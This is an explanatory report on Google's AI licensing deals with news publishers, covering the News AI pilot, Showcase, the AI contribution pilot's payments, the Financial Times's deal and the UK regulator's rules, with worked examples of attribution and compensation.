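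Google controls the pages where the overviews appear, so it could answer the question by hiding them from a random half of visitors and comparing how many articles each half opens, how long people stay and how many subscribe. The publishers would have to supply the subscription figures. They could also run a rougher test on their own by comparing their visits from Google News before and after the overviews began, although a busy month for news could easily hide the effect. Google has probably run some test of this kind in the past ten months.

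### Has Google kept its February promise?

Google has delivered one of the two things Connal promised in February, the more scaled approach. Even if the 400 publications belong to only 70 or so companies, 70 is still several times the number of outlets Google reportedly planned to start with. Small local titles have also joined, which suggests that Google can now sign publishers without a long negotiation over each one.

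It is unclear how much new money came with the growth. Google already had partnerships with more than 3,000 publications, platforms and content providers when it launched the pilot, and Ponsford described the first pilot deals as an extension of those arrangements. A newspaper that swaps a Showcase contract for a pilot contract adds one to the October count, but its income may stay the same or fall. Google has not disclosed how many of the 400 it was already paying.

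Deals focused on the user experience are harder to find. Such a deal would presumably lead to a product made with a particular publisher, such as a tool for asking questions about the FT's company coverage or a local briefing from Reach's reporters. The FT, CNN and Reach each announced its own agreement, so Google is at least willing to sign prominent publishers one by one, but none of the three has announced a product like that. CNN and Reach described their agreements in nearly the same terms, as enhanced content rights in support of experimental AI features. Google may still be building more tailored products, since the CNN agreement runs for several years.

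Readers haven't gained much yet either. In October 2026, Google was testing article overviews and audio briefings, the same features it had announced ten months earlier. The main visible improvement was that people could choose the topics of their briefings. Katz (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?* that being paid for journalism does not necessarily give publishers more control over how readers find it. Publishers had asked Connal for more control, and nothing Google has announced about the pilot provides it.

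## What rights must publishers grant, and what happens if they refuse?

Publishers that join the News AI pilot reportedly have to let Google use their journalism for training, grounding and AI Mode, as well as for the previews and briefings in Google News. Those that refuse may eventually lose a yearly fee from Google News Showcase, the older programme whose contracts the pilot builds on. Many of them already rely on this fee. Google has not confirmed the required rights or the possible loss of the fee, and most of what outsiders know about the contracts comes from anonymous sources.

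### What was Google News Showcase for?

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, launched Showcase on 1 October 2020 and committed $1bn to it over three years. Publishers chose which of their stories to feature and added extras such as timelines and bullet points, and Google displayed the results in its News app. Nearly 200 publications in six countries had joined by launch day, according to *Why Google's $1 billion deal with news publishers isn't the end* (Meyer, 2020). Two of them, Der Spiegel and Infobae, were among the first named members of the News AI pilot five years later. By August 2026, Showcase had 2,800 publications in 33 countries.

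Showcase paid the larger publishers well for little work. Ponsford (2026) wrote in *The prisoner's dilemma* that national publishers and bigger regional groups in the UK received £1m or more a year for a place in "an obscure corner of Google News". An earlier Press Gazette investigation reported concerns that Showcase sent news websites only "dribbles" of traffic.

Critics concluded that Showcase was mostly an excuse to pay publishers who might otherwise sue or campaign for new laws. The pattern of payments gives this view some support. Press Gazette found that publishers in Australia, where political pressure was highest, were getting better offers than news companies in larger countries. Australia passed a law in February 2021 that could force Google to bargain with publishers. Nobody has ever used that power, but the threat alone put pressure on Google, according to Agência Pública's *Inside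 Big Tech's playbook to halt media compensation laws* (2025). In California, Google paused new Showcase deals while legislators considered a bill that would have made it pay for news, as the company explained in *Why the California Journalism Preservation Act is putting support of the news*. Google may have had ordinary financial reasons to limit spending before a possible new charge, but it explicitly linked Showcase money to the legislation.

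The contracts may have discouraged complaints too. The European Publishers Council, a trade body, said in 2020 that Google had earlier proposed a term that would let it end a deal immediately if the publisher joined a legal claim or complaint over its use of news. Axel Springer, the German owner of Bild, stayed out of Showcase at launch because it didn't want to weaken its position under an upcoming EU copyright law, Meyer reported.

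### What did The Information report?

Google wanted broad rights from pilot members, which could include permission to train its AI models, according to PYMNTS's summary of The Information's 25 June 2026 story. Publishers that declined would eventually lose the annual fee they receive for having their articles featured in Google News, because Google planned to end the programme that pays it. PYMNTS did not name the programme, but the description fits Showcase.

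The account came from one unnamed source, and its wording, "could include", does not establish that every contract contains a training clause. A Google spokesperson told The Information that the company was expanding its partnerships because people's news preferences were changing, and repeated the pilot's stated aim of more engaged audiences. The statement neither confirmed nor denied the training rights or the end of the fee.

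Ponsford wrote six weeks later that Google was offering most major UK news publishers confidential deals that gave it access to their content for training, grounding and AI Mode. He understood that the deals last two years, come on take-it-or-leave-it terms, and include non-disclosure agreements and clauses against suing Google. One major publisher said it could leave with 90 days' notice. The Guardian and the FT, which had already signed, were each earning single-figure millions a year.

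These terms go well beyond what Google has said publicly. Under a contract like the one Ponsford described, a newspaper that agreed to previews on its own Google News page would also be agreeing to let AI Mode use its reporting to answer questions.

Ponsford and The Information both report that Google wants much more than display rights. Ponsford's sources appear to be in the UK industry, so his account is probably independent of The Information's, but neither outlet published a contract. Terms may differ between countries or publishers, and the FT's early contract could be narrower.

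### Is Google closing Showcase?

Ponsford asked Google whether AI deals were now replacing Showcase deals. A spokesperson replied that Google continues to work with publishers through Showcase and to "renew Showcase agreements". This is the clearest public statement so far, but it leaves the question open because Google could renew a contract in 2026 for the last time. Google has not announced a closing date for Showcase.

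Jason Kint, who runs Digital Content Next, said Google was offering the new deals to all its Showcase partners in the UK. Google may be planning to replace Showcase with the new deals, or it may have chosen these publishers simply because it already paid them.

The pilot grew from just over 200 publications in early August to more than 400 by mid-October. Reach's many brands alone could account for more than half of the increase, so it is also hard to tell from this growth whether publishers were hurrying to sign before their fees disappeared.

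The uncertainty itself puts pressure on publishers. Kint said they build the Showcase fee into their annual plans, and that losing it would probably mean laying off journalists. Although he has criticised Google for years, he expected very few publishers to refuse to sign.

### Is Google really paying for the features?

David Buttle, who runs a media consultancy and was previously the FT's director of platform strategy and public affairs, had predicted much of this before either report. Five days after Google announced the pilot, he argued in *Google's AI deals repeat Showcase playbook* (Buttle, 2025) that Google's real purpose was to keep access to journalism for its main AI products and to head off lawsuits and regulation, and that the pilot's visible features were secondary.

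Buttle's argument depends on timing. In December 2025, a publisher that wanted to appear in Google Search had little choice about AI Overviews, so Google did not need to buy permission. Buttle expected regulators to make Google give publishers detailed control over how it used their work. Permission would then be very valuable, so Google would benefit from securing it in contracts beforehand, while publishers still had little bargaining power.

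He also said Google could instead build a marketplace in which publishers would set their prices and earn money each time AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini summarised an article. Under a flat fee, Google pays the same amount however many times it uses a newspaper's work.

Buttle acknowledged that the details of the agreements were secret and that he was inferring their purpose from Google's wording and their resemblance to Showcase. Later events have supported much of his inference. In June 2026 the CMA ruled that UK publishers must be able to opt out of training without losing their place in search results, and within weeks The Information and Press Gazette were reporting that Google wanted much wider rights. One person with close knowledge of Google told Ponsford that the agreements were really "no-sue deals" and that Google was "renting peace". Buttle also thought Google would probably exclude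 smaller publishers, but by October the pilot included Oil City News in Wyoming.

Showcase may have been a hidden product, but the pilot's previews and briefings exist, and Google is still developing them. Publishers also have their own reasons to sign. At the February conference, Slade spoke of "pioneering moves" to reward original work, according to Press Gazette, and his remarks did not suggest that he was being paid to keep quiet. One UK publisher told Ponsford that it planned to sign after weighing the money against the traffic it was losing to AI Overviews. Another gave Google some credit for trying to put its use of journalism on a legal footing when other AI companies took it without asking.

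A single contract covering several uses is also easier to manage. Suppose the previews of the FT's long investigations keep giving away the ending. Google's engineers might fix this by fine-tuning a model on examples of good previews. If the contract covered only display, they would first have to ask the FT for permission, and then every other publisher in the pilot.

This justifies a training clause limited to the features in the pilot, but not permission to train Gemini in general, which would help Google in products unrelated to Google News. Neither The Information's account nor Ponsford's makes clear which kind of clause the contracts contain, and this matters more to Buttle's case than the quality of the previews.

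### What if a publisher wants the fee but not the training?

Take a regional newspaper group that earns £1m a year from Showcase. Google offers it £1.1m a year to join the pilot. The group is happy to supply articles for previews, but it objects to training. Its managers think training would cost it £400,000 a year, partly because readers would get more of its local knowledge from chatbots and partly because other AI companies would pay less for an archive that Google had already used. (All the figures are invented.)

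| Choice | Fee from Google | Estimated cost of training | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Showcase | £1.0m | None | £1.0m |
| Join the pilot | £1.1m | £0.4m | £0.7m |
| Refuse after Showcase closes | None | None | None |

The group values the right to train at £400,000, so it would refuse if Google asked for that right separately and offered an extra £100,000. While Showcase stays open, the group can refuse and keep its £1m. Once Google closes Showcase, the group must choose between a deal worth a net £700,000 and nothing, so it signs. Google gets the right for the extra £100,000, and the group is £300,000 a year worse off than before the offer.

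The group can refuse the deal, but it cannot move its readers' searches to another search engine, and Google may still use its public web pages for AI answers unless the group can opt out. Google could answer that it never owed anyone the £1m, and that a buyer that no longer wants one product can offer to buy another. That would be a full answer in a market with several search engines of similar size.

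When a contract bundles everything into one fee, the group also has no separate price for training to show another AI company, or a court, as the going rate. Kint thinks Google wants the price hidden because paying every publisher a stated price for content would cut into its profit margins.

Google has bundled payments in this way before. A 2019 French law gave news publishers a right to payment when online platforms display their work, and in April 2020 the country's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, ordered Google to negotiate that payment in good faith. Google insisted on discussing a wider partnership built around Showcase. The authority found in *Remuneration of related rights for press publishers and agencies* (2021) that payment for existing uses had become a minor part of the package, "with no separate financial valuation". The newspaper Libération told investigators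 it had no idea how much Google thought its rights were worth. The authority fined Google €500m.

The authority added in *Decision 21-D-17 of July 12, 2021* that Google was free to propose Showcase but should have let publishers negotiate separately over the existing uses. In Germany, Google later agreed to let publishers license their press rights outside a Showcase contract, according to Bundeskartellamt's *Improvements for publishers using Google News Showcase*. The French decision enforced specific orders under a specific law, so it doesn't make the pilot's contracts unlawful. But the two cases together weaken the argument from simplicity, because Google has already had to keep such rights separate in two large countries.

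### Why don't publishers refuse together?

An adviser to major publishers told Ponsford that the publishers face a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all would do better if they all cooperated. If one newspaper refuses Google's terms, its rivals collect the money and the extra links, and Google can usually get the same story from one of them. If every newspaper refused, Google would have far less current reporting to work with and might offer better terms.

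The comparison holds only if Google would pay more rather than do without the content, which probably depends on the publisher. Dozens of outlets cover a football match, so Google would lose little if one withdrew. But only the FT has the documents behind its investigation of the retailer's debt, and a rival's summary would be a poor substitute until other reporters caught up. Publishers with distinctive reporting therefore have the most power to hold out, yet the FT was among the first in Britain to sign.

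The 90-day exit offers publishers less protection than it seems to, because leaving doesn't undo any training. When a publisher leaves, its direct feed presumably stops, and Google can no longer rely on the contract to use new articles in AI Mode. But if the newspaper group signed in January and left in April, it would already have given Google most of the training value for about three months' fees.

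The same adviser warned that Google might win the consumer AI market within two years and then have no need to pay publishers. But Google will still need fresh reporting for grounding. Whether it has to pay for that reporting when the first contracts run out will depend largely on whether publishers can stop it from taking the same articles from the open web.

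## How does Google pay websites that contribute to its AI answers?

Google has begun paying some websites for the open web pages used in its AI answers, without negotiating a contract with each one. In the AI contribution pilot, about 100 publishers earn money when Google judges that their pages contributed significantly to an answer in the Gemini app, AI Overviews or AI Mode. One publisher earns more than $1m a year, while some small sites have earned less than $1,000 over several months. Google has not explained how it calculates the amounts.

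### How does a website join?

When Google brought adverts to AI Overviews in October 2024, a spokesperson said the company would not share the revenue with publishers whose material the overviews cited, Fortune (2024) reported. The pilot does pay websites whose pages feed the answers, but Google has not described the payments as a share of that revenue.

The tests began after late September 2025, according to a person close to Google who spoke to The Information. Outsiders noticed them in April 2026, when Barry Schwartz, who writes about search marketing, found links to an "AI contribution pilot" in Google's support pages. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Testing AI Contribution Report* (2026), he guessed that the report would show site owners how often AI answers cited them, but it turned out to show their earnings.

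In June, Google said it was trying a new way to partner with websites that help keep AI answers fresh and factual through grounding, but it did not name the program or mention payment. Erickson, a Google vice-president for public policy, described it in *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem* and listed it under collaborations "beyond news", apart from the News AI pilot. Most of the detail comes from *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026), published on 14 September in the trade publication Digiday.

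Google invites a website to take part. The owner accepts the programme's terms in the settings of Search Console, Google's free dashboard for website owners. A new panel then shows a monthly earnings figure with some history. Google sends the money to the owner's bank account, and the owner can cancel at any time.

The amount Google pays may differ from the figure in the panel because of tax and local payment thresholds, according to the Google help page quoted in *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (Schwartz, 2026). Companies with payment thresholds usually hold small sums until they reach a minimum, so a site that earns a few dollars a month could wait a long time for its first payment.

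Digital Matters' *Google's AI Contribution Pilot* (2026) makes a good case that the dashboard matters more than the amounts paid. Earlier AI licensing deals were negotiated, so a publisher needed a lawyer and an audience large enough to interest the buyer. A small trade association that publishes forty articles a year has neither, but it may well have a Search Console account. Such a site will benefit only if Google opens the pilot to sites it has not invited, which it has not promised to do. A site that doesn't negotiate also gives up the chance to ask for more money.

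Google also pays more than 5,500 European news publications to display their content in Search, under a programme called Extended News Previews. Erickson wrote that this includes the AI features. Unlike the contribution pilot, the programme does not pay for influence on what the model writes.

### What counts as a contribution?

Google says in the help page that it pays for web content only at the stage where the content can "significantly influence what response is generated". It pays nothing for pages that only confirm a fact or that it links to after the model has written the answer.

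Suppose a user asks why the retailer's shares have fallen. The model writes its answer from a rival newspaper's article, and Google's system then adds a link to the FT's investigation. If both sites were in the pilot, the rival could earn money from this answer but the FT would not. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* that Search Console can count such a link as an appearance in an AI answer even though it earns nothing. Publishers therefore can't estimate their earnings by counting how often Google cites them.

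Davies and Guaglione reported that Google pays more for value than for raw usage. If Google paid per use, it might give a publisher one cent each time an answer drew on one of its pages. A page used in 100,000 answers would earn $1,000, and the publisher could check the sum if it had the count. When Google pays for value, it decides how much the page added. The same 100,000 answers might earn $5,000 if the page contained something nobody else had, or nothing if it repeated what was already on a dozen other sites. (These rates are invented.)

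Paying for value could favour serious journalism, such as newspaper reporting based on documents that took months to obtain, provided that Google can recognise the contribution. A fee per use would reward websites for producing many pages on common questions, whether or not those pages added anything.

Publishers had been asking for more predictable payments. Digiday reported that they were interested in hybrid deals, which combine a flat fee with payments that rise with usage. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that sells adverts for independent websites, argued that publishers should share in the gains as AI products begin to make money. The pilot's payments vary, but no flat fee has been reported, and the amounts depend on Google's judgement rather than a count of usage.

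Google has not said publicly what makes a contribution significant or how it calculates the payment for one. The panel in Search Console does little to explain a site's earnings. If they fall from $3,000 to $1,000, the owner can't tell whether people asked fewer questions about the site's subject, a competitor published a better page, or Google changed the formula.

Google has a plausible reason to keep some of this secret. Website owners have long adjusted their pages to suit Google's ranking system, and publishing the payment formula would let them do the same to earn more from AI answers. The Information reported that some participants already see the pilot as a way to learn which content is most valuable to Google's AI so they can produce more of it. But Google could show each publisher which of its pages had earned money, and in how many answers, without publishing the formula.

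### Why is contribution hard to measure?

Even if every record were open, people could reasonably disagree about how to divide the money. Suppose Google has $1 to pay for an answer about the retailer. It assigns 80 cents to the part explaining that the company hid a large debt and 20 cents to the part about how far the shares fell. The model had three pages to work from. The FT's investigation and a rival's rewrite of it both describe the debt, and a stock-market page gives the share price.

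One way to measure a page's contribution is to remove it, have the model answer again and see what is missing. Without the FT's page, the model can still get the debt from the rival's page, so the FT's measured contribution is zero. The rival's is also zero, for the same reason. Only the stock-market page supplies something the others lack, so it earns 20 cents. Nobody earns the other 80 cents, which was for the more important part of the answer.

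Another way is to add the pages one at a time and credit each with the value it adds. The result depends on the order, so the method averages over every possible order. The FT's page comes before the rival's in half of the orders and earns 80 cents each time. In the other half it adds nothing, so its average is 40 cents. The rival's average is the same, and the stock-market page always adds 20 cents. Economists call this average the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley.

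| Page | What it supplies | Payment by removal | Payment by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT investigation | The hidden debt | $0.00 | $0.40 |
| Rival's rewrite | The hidden debt | $0.00 | $0.40 |
| Stock-market page | The fall in the shares | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Total | | $0.20 | $1.00 |

Averaging at least pays out the whole dollar, but it gives the rival as much as the FT, which did the reporting. If ten newspapers had rewritten the story and the model had used all of them, the FT would earn about seven cents. To pay the FT more, Google would have to work out who found the information first, which the text of the answer doesn't show.

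The result also depends on the model's training. If Gemini had been trained on text about the debt, it might mention the debt without any of the three pages. Both methods would then give the FT and its rival no credit for that part of the answer, so a publisher that lets Google train on its archive might reduce its later earnings from grounding.

Averaging also takes a lot of computation. To apply it exactly, Google would have to generate an answer with every possible combination of pages, which means eight answers for three pages and 1,024 for ten. At the scale of Google Search, it would almost certainly need an estimate that takes less computation. Google has not said whether it uses either method, or how it sets the equivalent of the 80 and 20 cents.

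### How much have publishers earned?

The payout figures come from anonymous sources, and several retellings are unclear about the periods they cover. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, quotes the original passage from The Information. One publisher that joined early "is earning more than $1 million a year". Another, which joined a few months before the report, had earned about $50,000 to $60,000. Smaller sites had earned less than $1,000 over several months.

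The $1m is therefore a yearly rate. In *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*, Abu-Fadel (2026) describes the publisher as "on pace" for that amount, and since the tests were less than a year old, it had probably not collected a full year's payments. The $50,000 to $60,000 is a running total, which works out to $200,000 to $240,000 a year if it was earned in three months, or $120,000 to $144,000 a year if it was earned in five.

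Several small and midsize sites said their payments were less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. Some coverage, including the headline of Schwartz's article, applied that figure to the whole pilot. Rijo shows why this can't be right for the largest reported earner, which would need $1bn in advertising revenue for $1m to be 0.1% of it. According to The Information, the $1m was a larger share of that publisher's revenue than the $50,000 to $60,000 was of the other publisher's.

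Sites about anime, gaming and other subjects with devoted followings tend to earn more, and Abu-Fadel adds that these subjects have less competing coverage. This would be consistent with Google paying less for pages that have many substitutes, though fans may also ask more questions. If Google does pay less for such pages, routine news would probably earn less because many outlets cover the same events.

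According to Digital Matters, one publisher executive called the early payments "peanuts" compared with advertising revenue, and another spoke of "lowball numbers". Davies and Guaglione found that the pilot appealed more to small and midsize publishers than to large ones. Rijo noted that several larger publishers have declined to join, hoping Google will offer more. They may also worry that a low price will become the norm once enough publishers accept it.

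### Is the pilot a legal fig leaf?

Davies and Guaglione wrote that critics see the programme less as a meaningful payout than as "a legal fig leaf" that mainly helps Google defend its use of other people's work. Penske Media is suing Google over AI Overviews, and regulators in Britain and the European Union have been examining how it treats publishers. The pilot lets Google tell Penske and the regulators that it pays for contributions to AI answers, and it can keep the payments low because it sets the price.

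Danielle Coffey, who runs the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body for publishers, had already objected to leaving payment to Google's discretion. She told Digiday that Google's "position on willingness is mostly immaterial" because the law should decide what the company must pay for. She was talking about AI licensing in general, and training in particular, but her objection also applies to a scheme that Google can change or end at any time.

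The secrecy gives critics more reason for suspicion. Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026) repeats Digiday's quote from an executive who called the pilot "quite black box". An executive at a participating publisher also wanted more transparency but hoped Google was setting a useful precedent by paying publishers directly for content. Another participant told The Information that Google seems to be testing a deal in which it uses publishers' content and decides for itself what it is worth.

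Google told Digiday that the scheme is an early pilot to learn how best to reward high-quality content, and that the payments come on top of the traffic and tools it already provides. The small scale fits this account. Even if 99 publishers each earned $240,000 a year and one earned $1m, the pilot would cost Google about $25m a year, compared with about $330m a year in Showcase's original budget. Erratic payments are also normal in a trial, since Google may be changing the formula as it learns.

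The second half of the reply is weaker because AI answers reduce the traffic that the payments are supposed to supplement. An early test doesn't have to be so opaque, and participants could advise Google better if they knew what it was measuring.

Google's motive for the pilot is not publicly known, and the company could want both to learn and to protect itself. If the pilot is mainly a gesture meant to protect Google, it is risky, because once Google has paid 100 publishers for contributing to AI answers, it will find it harder to persuade a court or regulator that such contributions have no price.

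### Do the payments make up for lost traffic?

Imagine a publisher that gets 10 million visits a month from Google Search and earns $20 in advertising for every thousand. Search brings it $200,000 a month, or $2.4m a year. If it loses a third of those visits, roughly the fall in Chartbeat's data for 2025, it loses about $67,000 a month, or $800,000 a year. (The publisher and its figures are invented.)

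| Reported payment | Invented publisher's loss over the same period | Share of the loss covered |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1m a year | $800,000 | More than all of it |
| $50,000 to $60,000 over "a few months" | $200,000 over three months, or $333,000 over five | 15% to 30% |
| Less than $1,000 over "several months" | At least $200,000 | Less than 0.5% |

The last row is unfair to Google, because a small website would not have 10 million search visits. The payments reported as a share of revenue allow a better comparison. If a site of any size gets half its advertising revenue from Google Search visitors and loses a third of those visitors, its advertising revenue falls by about 17%. A payment of less than 0.1% of revenue replaces less than one dollar in every 160 lost.

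These sums can't show whether any actual participant is better or worse off, because the reports don't identify the publishers or include their traffic losses. The publisher earning $1m may have lost several times as much, or its traffic may have grown. If AI answers caused only half of the fall in search traffic, the invented publisher would lose $400,000 a year from them, and payments at the middle rate would cover between 30% and 60% of that loss. The $20 figure is also a guess and excludes subscriptions.

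The comparison also doesn't show whether a publisher should join. A site that turns down the pilot gets no payment, but Google can presumably keep using its pages in AI answers, so the site doesn't regain its lost visitors. A site owner might therefore reasonably accept $900 while thinking it far too little. The $800,000 would matter much more to the decision if the publisher could withdraw from AI answers, recover some of those visits and keep its place in the ordinary search results.

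## Why did the Financial Times sign, and how do Google's terms compare with other AI deals?

The FT had more to gain from Google than a small website earning $900 did. Google reportedly pays the newspaper single-digit millions a year, and the FT's chief executive, Jon Slade, hoped early deals would change how AI companies reward journalism. The fee looks ordinary for a single newspaper compared with what OpenAI and Amazon pay. But Google's bargaining position is unusual because it already copies publishers' pages for its search engine, and most publishers would lose too much by blocking it.

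### What did Slade hope to get?

Slade wanted AI companies to pay for original reporting. In the speech announcing the deal, he said the existing system rewarded copies and clickbait, and that money should go to newsrooms that check their stories and invest in investigations. FT Strategies' *Human judgement becomes the differentiating factor* quotes him at greater length, arguing that content is now abundant but human judgement is still slow and costly. He thought Google would benefit too, because fair pay would keep its AI products accurate. This is a good argument for paying the press as a whole, but it gives Google less reason to pay any single newspaper, since Google's answers would barely suffer if one paper cut its staff.

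Tobitt also quoted Slade thanking Google for recognising "the things that matter to us in a licensing arrangement". Slade didn't list them there, but in Media Voices' *The FT’s Jon Slade on leveraging AI*, he described a "Big Red Button" that the FT requires in every deal with a maker of large language models. If the FT dislikes how a company uses its work, it can press the button to cut off the archive and stop its material appearing in answers. The button can't undo training, which Slade compared to taking "the salt out of the soup". In a later talk, he gave misuse and missing credit as reasons to press it, according to Tinworth's (2026) live notes, *How the Financial Times is putting audience at the heart*.

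If Slade kept to his rule, the Google contract also lets the FT stop Google from using its stories. If it requires the 90 days' notice that another publisher described to Ponsford, Google could keep using them for three months after a dispute. The FT may have negotiated a shorter notice period, but its contract is secret.

Slade's remaining reason was the chance to shape the market early, which he called "an opportunity to reset the dynamics". The FT had already learned from signing early with OpenAI. Matt Rogerson, the FT's head of public policy, told Digiday that OpenAI's data on the use of FT journalism had been helpful, while Google's Search Console still provided too little information. There is less evidence that the FT has changed anyone's terms. By August 2026 Google was reportedly offering other British publishers a take-it-or-leave-it contract, and in September Slade said the market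 still had no standards.

He gave no price. *Financial Times grows business to record revenue of £566m for 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) put the FT Group's operating profit that year at £51.8m. If Google pays between £1m and £9m, the fee equals 0.2% to 1.6% of the group's 2025 revenue. But the FT has already paid to produce the articles, so most of the fee is probably profit, and £9m would be 17% of the group's 2025 operating profit.

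Slade doesn't seem to expect such income to last. He told Media Voices that he was broadly happy with what AI companies had paid, but that licensing journalism to big technology companies for training was not a sustainable business. He thought the companies would pay consistently only if regulators pressed them much harder. A short pilot fits that view because the FT can take the money without relying on it in its budget.

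### How did the FT go from criticising Google to licensing its work?

In October 2024 a British minister told a parliamentary inquiry that the FT had an agreement with Google. Rogerson wrote to the House of Lords to correct her, because the FT had taken part in Showcase but had licensed nothing to Google for AI. He argued that Google had broken its "social contract" with publishers by summarising their articles instead of sending readers to them (Tobitt, 2024, *News organisations are forced to accept Google AI crawlers*).

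The FT was already working with other AI companies. It had signed a licence with OpenAI in April 2024. Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) also records an August 2024 agreement with ProRata, a start-up that estimates how much each publisher contributed to an AI answer and shares half its revenue with publishers in those proportions. If an answer earned ten cents and the FT supplied 40% of it, the FT would get two cents. In October 2024, Microsoft named the FT as a supplier of Copilot Daily, a spoken news summary that uses only authorised sources.

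Rogerson told the Lords that the OpenAI licence and the ProRata test, which was still private, began to align the interests of publishers and AI companies. Google, by contrast, promises publishers no fixed share of revenue in its AI contribution pilot.

By January 2026, Rogerson expected large technology companies to buy more licences to avoid legal trouble. He pointed to the $1.5bn that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had to pay in a case over unlawful access to copyrighted work. He also said he would be surprised if the FT weren't talking to Google. Slade announced the deal a month later, after what he called "a long road".

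The FT Group also does business with Google through its consultancy, FT Strategies. The consultancy says its partnership with the Google News Initiative has supported more than 1,000 publishers, and the two have worked together on research into news audiences and reader registration. In its account of the partnership, FT Strategies doesn't say how much Google contributed. The partnership gives the FT Group a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Google, but the newspaper has still asked regulators to restrain the company.

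### What did the FT ask the UK regulator for?

The CMA opened a consultation on new rules for Google on 28 January 2026, two weeks before Slade announced the deal. In its response, the Financial Times asked for separate choices over training, fine-tuning and grounding. It wanted to make each choice for a whole section of its website or a single page.

Controls like these would let the FT allow Google to base answers on its daily market reports but not on the investigation into the retailer's debt. The FT could also allow training on articles from 2010 but not on this week's. A single switch for the whole website would force it to treat its most valuable and most routine stories the same way.

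The FT was particularly worried about fine-tuning, which it thought could replace some grounding over time. A newspaper might stop Google from fetching its pages to answer questions, but if Google could still fine-tune a model on those pages every week, the model might answer many of the same questions anyway. The newspaper's refusal would then achieve little.

In its response, the FT also asked for independent audits, figures for each AI feature, and a ban on Google getting withheld articles through public datasets or selling them on. It thought the CMA's proposed six-month implementation period was too long, and it wanted the CMA to be ready to impose stronger remedies, including structural ones, if the rules failed.

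It got much of what it wanted on controls. The CMA's final decision of 3 June, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), covers fine-tuning as part of training and requires page-level control over grounding in search. The CMA saw no convincing case for more detailed controls. It expects the rule to improve publishers' bargaining position with Google.

This makes the FT's own contract look awkward. The newspaper told the CMA that "bundled or imprecise controls" would weaken its ability to negotiate, yet if Ponsford's account of Google's terms applies to the FT, it sold the rights for training, grounding and AI Mode in one bundle. Selling a right is consistent with wanting the power to withhold it, since that power should raise the price, but the FT sold before it had that power. If its contract runs for two years, as Ponsford understands the others do, it will end in early 2028, and the FT can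 then negotiate with the controls in place.

### Why does a subscription newspaper see AI summaries differently?

Subscriptions bring in more than half of the FT's revenue, and the newspaper had 1.47 million digital subscribers in 2025. Ponsford noted that the FT and the Guardian, which both signed early, depend mostly on payments from readers, while many other publishers need large audiences for advertising.

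Consider a hypothetical free website that earns $20 from adverts for every thousand visits, and a hypothetical newspaper that charges subscribers $400 a year. If an AI summary keeps 1,000 people away, the free site loses $20. The newspaper may lose almost nothing if those people wanted one fact and would have left at the paywall. But if one subscriber cancels because she gets enough from AI answers, the newspaper loses $400 a year, as much as the free site would lose from 20,000 missing visits.

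The newspaper therefore has to care more about how much of a story a summary reveals than about how many people read the summary. Two sentences on the retailer's hidden debt might persuade a reader to subscribe, but an answer that also covers the documents, the interviews and the likely effect on lenders might make a subscription seem unnecessary.

The FT's licences vary in ways that fit this concern. Slade told Media Voices that some include much of the archive and others very little. Some provide a live feed, others a delayed one, and only some let the AI company show FT material to users. A delay would let an AI company use last month's market news while readers still had to pay for today's.

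Slade wants the FT to be "both the data and the destination", selling its journalism to AI companies while still giving readers a reason to visit. The FT has its own chatbot, Ask FT, which answers questions using 25 years of its articles. Rogerson has also suggested that subscribers could connect their FT accounts to the AI assistant they prefer, so the assistant could use paywalled articles on their behalf. The FT would then keep the subscription even if the reader never opened its website.

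As a subscription publisher, the FT can lose many more casual visits than an advertising-funded publisher like Reach before the loss threatens its business, so a fixed fee from Google is easier for it to accept. Traffic still matters to the FT because some casual visitors become subscribers and because it sells advertising. In 2025, advertising on its website and in its newspaper had its best year since 2012.

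### How do Google's terms compare with other deals?

Every price below comes from press reports. Most of the terms come from Press Gazette's tracker, and the Indian figure comes from *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker kept by the public relations publication Everything-PR.

| Buyer and publisher | Form of payment | Uses covered | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and the FT (2026) | Yearly income, apparently a fixed fee | AI pilot projects; reportedly training, grounding and AI Mode in similar contracts | Single-figure millions a year |
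| OpenAI and News Corp (2024) | Lump sum over several years | Answers in ChatGPT and improvement of OpenAI's products | More than $250m over five years |
| OpenAI and Indian Express Group (2026) | Yearly fee | Not reported | About $3m a year |
| Amazon and The New York Times (2025) | Yearly fee | Summaries and excerpts in Amazon products; training | $20m to $25m a year |
| Amazon and Reach (2026) | Usage fee | Amazon's Nova model and answers from Alexa | None |
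| Microsoft and People Inc (2025) | Usage fee through a marketplace | Microsoft's Copilot assistant | None |
| Meta and News Corp (2026) | Yearly fee | Archive and current news in Meta's AI tools | Up to $50m a year for at least three years |

News Corp's deals are the largest here, but they cover The Wall Street Journal, The Times, The Sun and other newspapers. Google's fee looks less low when the deals are adjusted for publisher size. Amazon's payment equals a little under 1% of The New York Times Company's 2024 revenue, while Google's is estimated at 0.2% to 1.6% of the FT's.

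The FT's own OpenAI licence is a closer comparison. Everything-PR lists a reported price of $5m to $10m a year, though the FT and OpenAI declined to discuss the terms with Nieman Lab. Google may therefore be paying the FT about as much as OpenAI does. But the FT could reasonably want more from Google, because AI answers in Google Search can take far more of its readers than ChatGPT can.

The rights Google reportedly wants are broad for a recent contract because they include AI training. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, finds that training rights are becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Le Monde's May 2025 deal with the AI search company Perplexity, for example, allowed its articles to be used in answers but not for training. The New York Times, however, sold training rights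 to Amazon that same month.

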